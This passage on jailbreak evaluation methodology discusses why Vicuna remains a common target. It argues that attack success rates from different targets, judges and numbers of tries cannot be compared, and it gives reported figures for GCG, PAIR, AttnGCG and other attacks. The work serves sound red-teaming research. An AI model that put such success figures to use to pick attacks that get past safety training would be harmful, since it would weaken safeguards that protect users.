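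Benchmarks also keep Vicuna in use. Vicuna is one of the four models JailbreakBench covers, so papers that adopt the benchmark, such as *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (2024), include it as a target by default.

Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of Vicuna's use as a target, so it is hard to say how quickly researchers are abandoning it. The habits that make its use a problem are better documented. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 34 generalised, at least in part, from the models tested to others without enough evidence. In 53, the details were too vague to identify the exact model, and none of these papers acknowledged the problem. The sample includes work that uses language models to find software bugs, so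 the rates for jailbreak papers alone could differ.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 evaluations in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of the test. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Describing a Vicuna result as a finding about "aligned models" is the same kind of mistake, although the evaluations they audited were not safety evaluations.

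### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an unknown probability. To define that probability, researchers have to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test set represents, and what the attacker may do, including the number of tries. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the experiments measure those probabilities accurately, which they call measurement validity.

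Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

One paper on Llama 2 13B Chat reported an 89 per cent success rate for a method that varies the model's sampling settings and 31 per cent for GCG. The sampling method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while GCG got one answer. Both attacks had the same target and judge, but their success rates measured different things because of the extra tries.

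The problem gets worse when two papers use different targets. PAIR succeeded on 69 per cent of requests to Vicuna 13B in JailbreakBench, and AttnGCG succeeded on 58 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat in its own paper. A reader might conclude that PAIR is 11 points stronger. If $R(a, m)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ on model $m$, the difference splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R(\text{PAIR}, \text{Vicuna}) - R(\text{PAIR}, \text{Llama})}_{\text{effect of the target}} + \underbrace{R(\text{PAIR}, \text{Llama}) - R(\text{AttnGCG}, \text{Llama})}_{\text{effect of the attack}}$$

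JailbreakBench also tested PAIR on Llama 2 7B Chat, where it never succeeded. The difference in target therefore accounts for +69 points and the difference in attack for −58, so PAIR's apparent lead becomes a 58-point deficit when both attacks are compared on the same target.

Even the figure of −58 is unreliable, because the two papers used different set-ups. Ordinary GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 45 points higher in the AttnGCG paper than in JailbreakBench, so comparing PAIR with AttnGCG reliably requires running both in one experiment.

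Using one judge throughout would not fully solve the measurement problem either. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) had two widely used judges score about 5.3 million answers and found biases of up to 24 per cent between models, even among models derived from Mistral 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and, where appropriate, each attack.

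*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this analysis is only qualitative and doesn't identify which gaps in the evidence more data would close. For Vicuna, at least, it is fairly clear that thousands of extra requests would give a more precise success rate but would show nothing about how Vicuna differs from another model.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their conditions to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. A single harmful answer from Vicuna proves that Vicuna can produce one, regardless of other measurements.

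### What a sound report contains

A report should give the target's baseline compliance rate, measured without the attack but with the same requests, judge and number of tries. Otherwise, readers may credit the attack with answers that the target would have given anyway.

**Per-request outcomes** show which requests succeeded under each condition, and they make a baseline correction exact. They also help rule out chance when two attacks have similar totals. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded on 48 of 100 requests and AttnGCG on 58. Suppose AttnGCG succeeded on the same 48 requests and ten more. If the attacks were equally good, chance would produce a ten-to-nil split only about once in 500 experiments. But the same totals could come from 52 requests on which only AttnGCG succeeded and 42 on which only GCG did, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Readers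 can tell these cases apart only from the per-request outcomes, which researchers can publish as a file of successes and failures without including any harmful answers.

Testing **several model families** rules out the possibility that an attack exploits a quirk of one developer's training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, propose an index of how concentrated an attack's success is. If the attack's success rates on $N$ models are $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the index is

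$$\frac{r_1^2 + \dots + r_N^2}{(r_1 + \dots + r_N)^2}$$

The index is 1 if the attack works on only one model and $1/N$ if it works equally well on all $N$ models. On the four JailbreakBench targets, the public role-play template scores 1.00, GCG 0.48, PAIR 0.36 and random search 0.25, the lowest possible value. The template and random search had looked equally good on Vicuna alone.

The index does not reflect how high the success rates are, so an attack that works 1 per cent of the time on every model also scores 0.25. Testing more targets doesn't correct for a bad judge either. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking changed depending on how it measured success.

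Stating **each target's safety training and release date** keeps readers from mistaking a successful attack on an imitation model or an old assistant for a failure of current safety training. Xu and colleagues list the year, size, type of access and alignment method for each of their ten targets, which don't include Vicuna, in a table. For Llama 3 8B, the methods include supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, while for Mistral 7B the table lists only a system prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of the Qwen models, the entry is "not disclosed".

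A name and a year may not be enough to identify a model. Evertz and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, trying to extract a secret from its instructions. The attacks succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time on the November 2023 version and 16.1 per cent on the January 2024 version.

Open models have a similar problem because people often run compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. In the same test, one set of compressed copies of Llama 2 7B had success rates from 6.6 to 29.6 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the uncompressed model. A paper that uses Vicuna should therefore give the version, size, precision and system prompt. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that most safety evaluations test a model at a single point in time and calls for repeated tests across releases.

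A **matched pair** consists of two models with the same base, one with safety training and one without. Comparing them rules out the base model's size, design and original training text as explanations for different results. Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat are close to a matched pair. In the AttnGCG experiments, GCG's success rate was 50 percentage points higher on Vicuna than on Llama 2 Chat at both sizes. Wang, Tu and colleagues ran Llama 2 Chat without a system prompt, so Meta's safety instructions can't explain this gap, though they might explain the one in JailbreakBench.

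Comparing results on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat also shows where a new attack improves on an old one. AttnGCG gained one point on each Vicuna model, but ten and four points on the Llama 2 Chat models. Leaving Vicuna out of the average was reasonable, but its scores would have been more informative beside Llama 2 Chat's in the main results than in an appendix.

This pair is still imperfect because Meta and LMSYS used different conversations and training methods. Researchers could isolate the effect of safety data by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same general instructions and adding safety examples to only one. Bianchi and colleagues made their safety-tuned LLaMA models in much this way. Researchers could also train a third copy with RLHF to test whether learning from preferences adds anything beyond copying good refusals.

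### When Vicuna is the right choice

Vicuna works well as a control because it refuses little, so a correctly implemented attack should succeed on it. Implementation mistakes are easy to make, and Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a single whitespace token cut GCG's success rate on a Llama 2 chat model by 28 per cent. If GCG fails on a safety-trained model, the cause could be strong refusals or a bug, but if it also fails on Vicuna, that suggests a bug or a weak search. Wertheizer and colleagues got a 5 per cent success rate when they attacked Vicuna directly, which is a warning sign of such a problem.

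The control is less useful for detecting subtle faults, since an attack can lose some of its strength and still score close to 100 per cent on Vicuna. It also doesn't show what happens without refusals, because Vicuna refuses most blunt requests. Zephyr, which answered 83 per cent of HarmBench's standard requests when asked plainly, would be better for testing whether a model of this size can understand a complicated attack prompt.

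Replication is another good reason to use Vicuna. Anyone checking a result from 2023 needs the model from the original paper, because a different result on a newer model could mean either that the first result was wrong or that the models had changed. But the replication has to use the same version of Vicuna, and many early papers don't report it.

### What better targets cost

Closed assistants are closer to what people use, but their owners can change or withdraw them. Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 May 2024, while Wang, Tu and colleagues were studying it. Before the update, they had measured a success rate of 15 per cent for suffixes developed on Llama 2 7B Chat. They got a different result afterwards and reported that one. If researchers record the exact version and date, later readers at least know what was tested, though they can't repeat the experiment once the model is no longer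 available.

Strong open models avoid this problem but need much more computation. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that an ordinary 500-step GCG run on a 7B model takes about 75 minutes per request, or 125 hours for 100 requests. They cut the total to roughly 17 hours by reusing calculations and shrinking the search. A 70B model needs about ten times as much computation per step, and its weights don't fit on a single A100 at normal precision.

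If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42 to 58 per cent. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small test can still reveal a large effect, and they concede that larger test sets would make such research harder for university groups.

A group with a fixed number of attack runs learns more by testing several models with fewer requests each. With 500 runs, it could measure the attack success rate of one model to within about 4 percentage points, or of five models of the same size to within about 10 points each. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat differed by 46 points on average in EasyJailbreak, so knowing how other models respond is far more useful than extra precision on one. A group with a single graphics card could run Vicuna 7B v1.5, Llama 2 7B Chat and three recent small models from other families, and spend any remaining money on one dated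 snapshot of a closed assistant.
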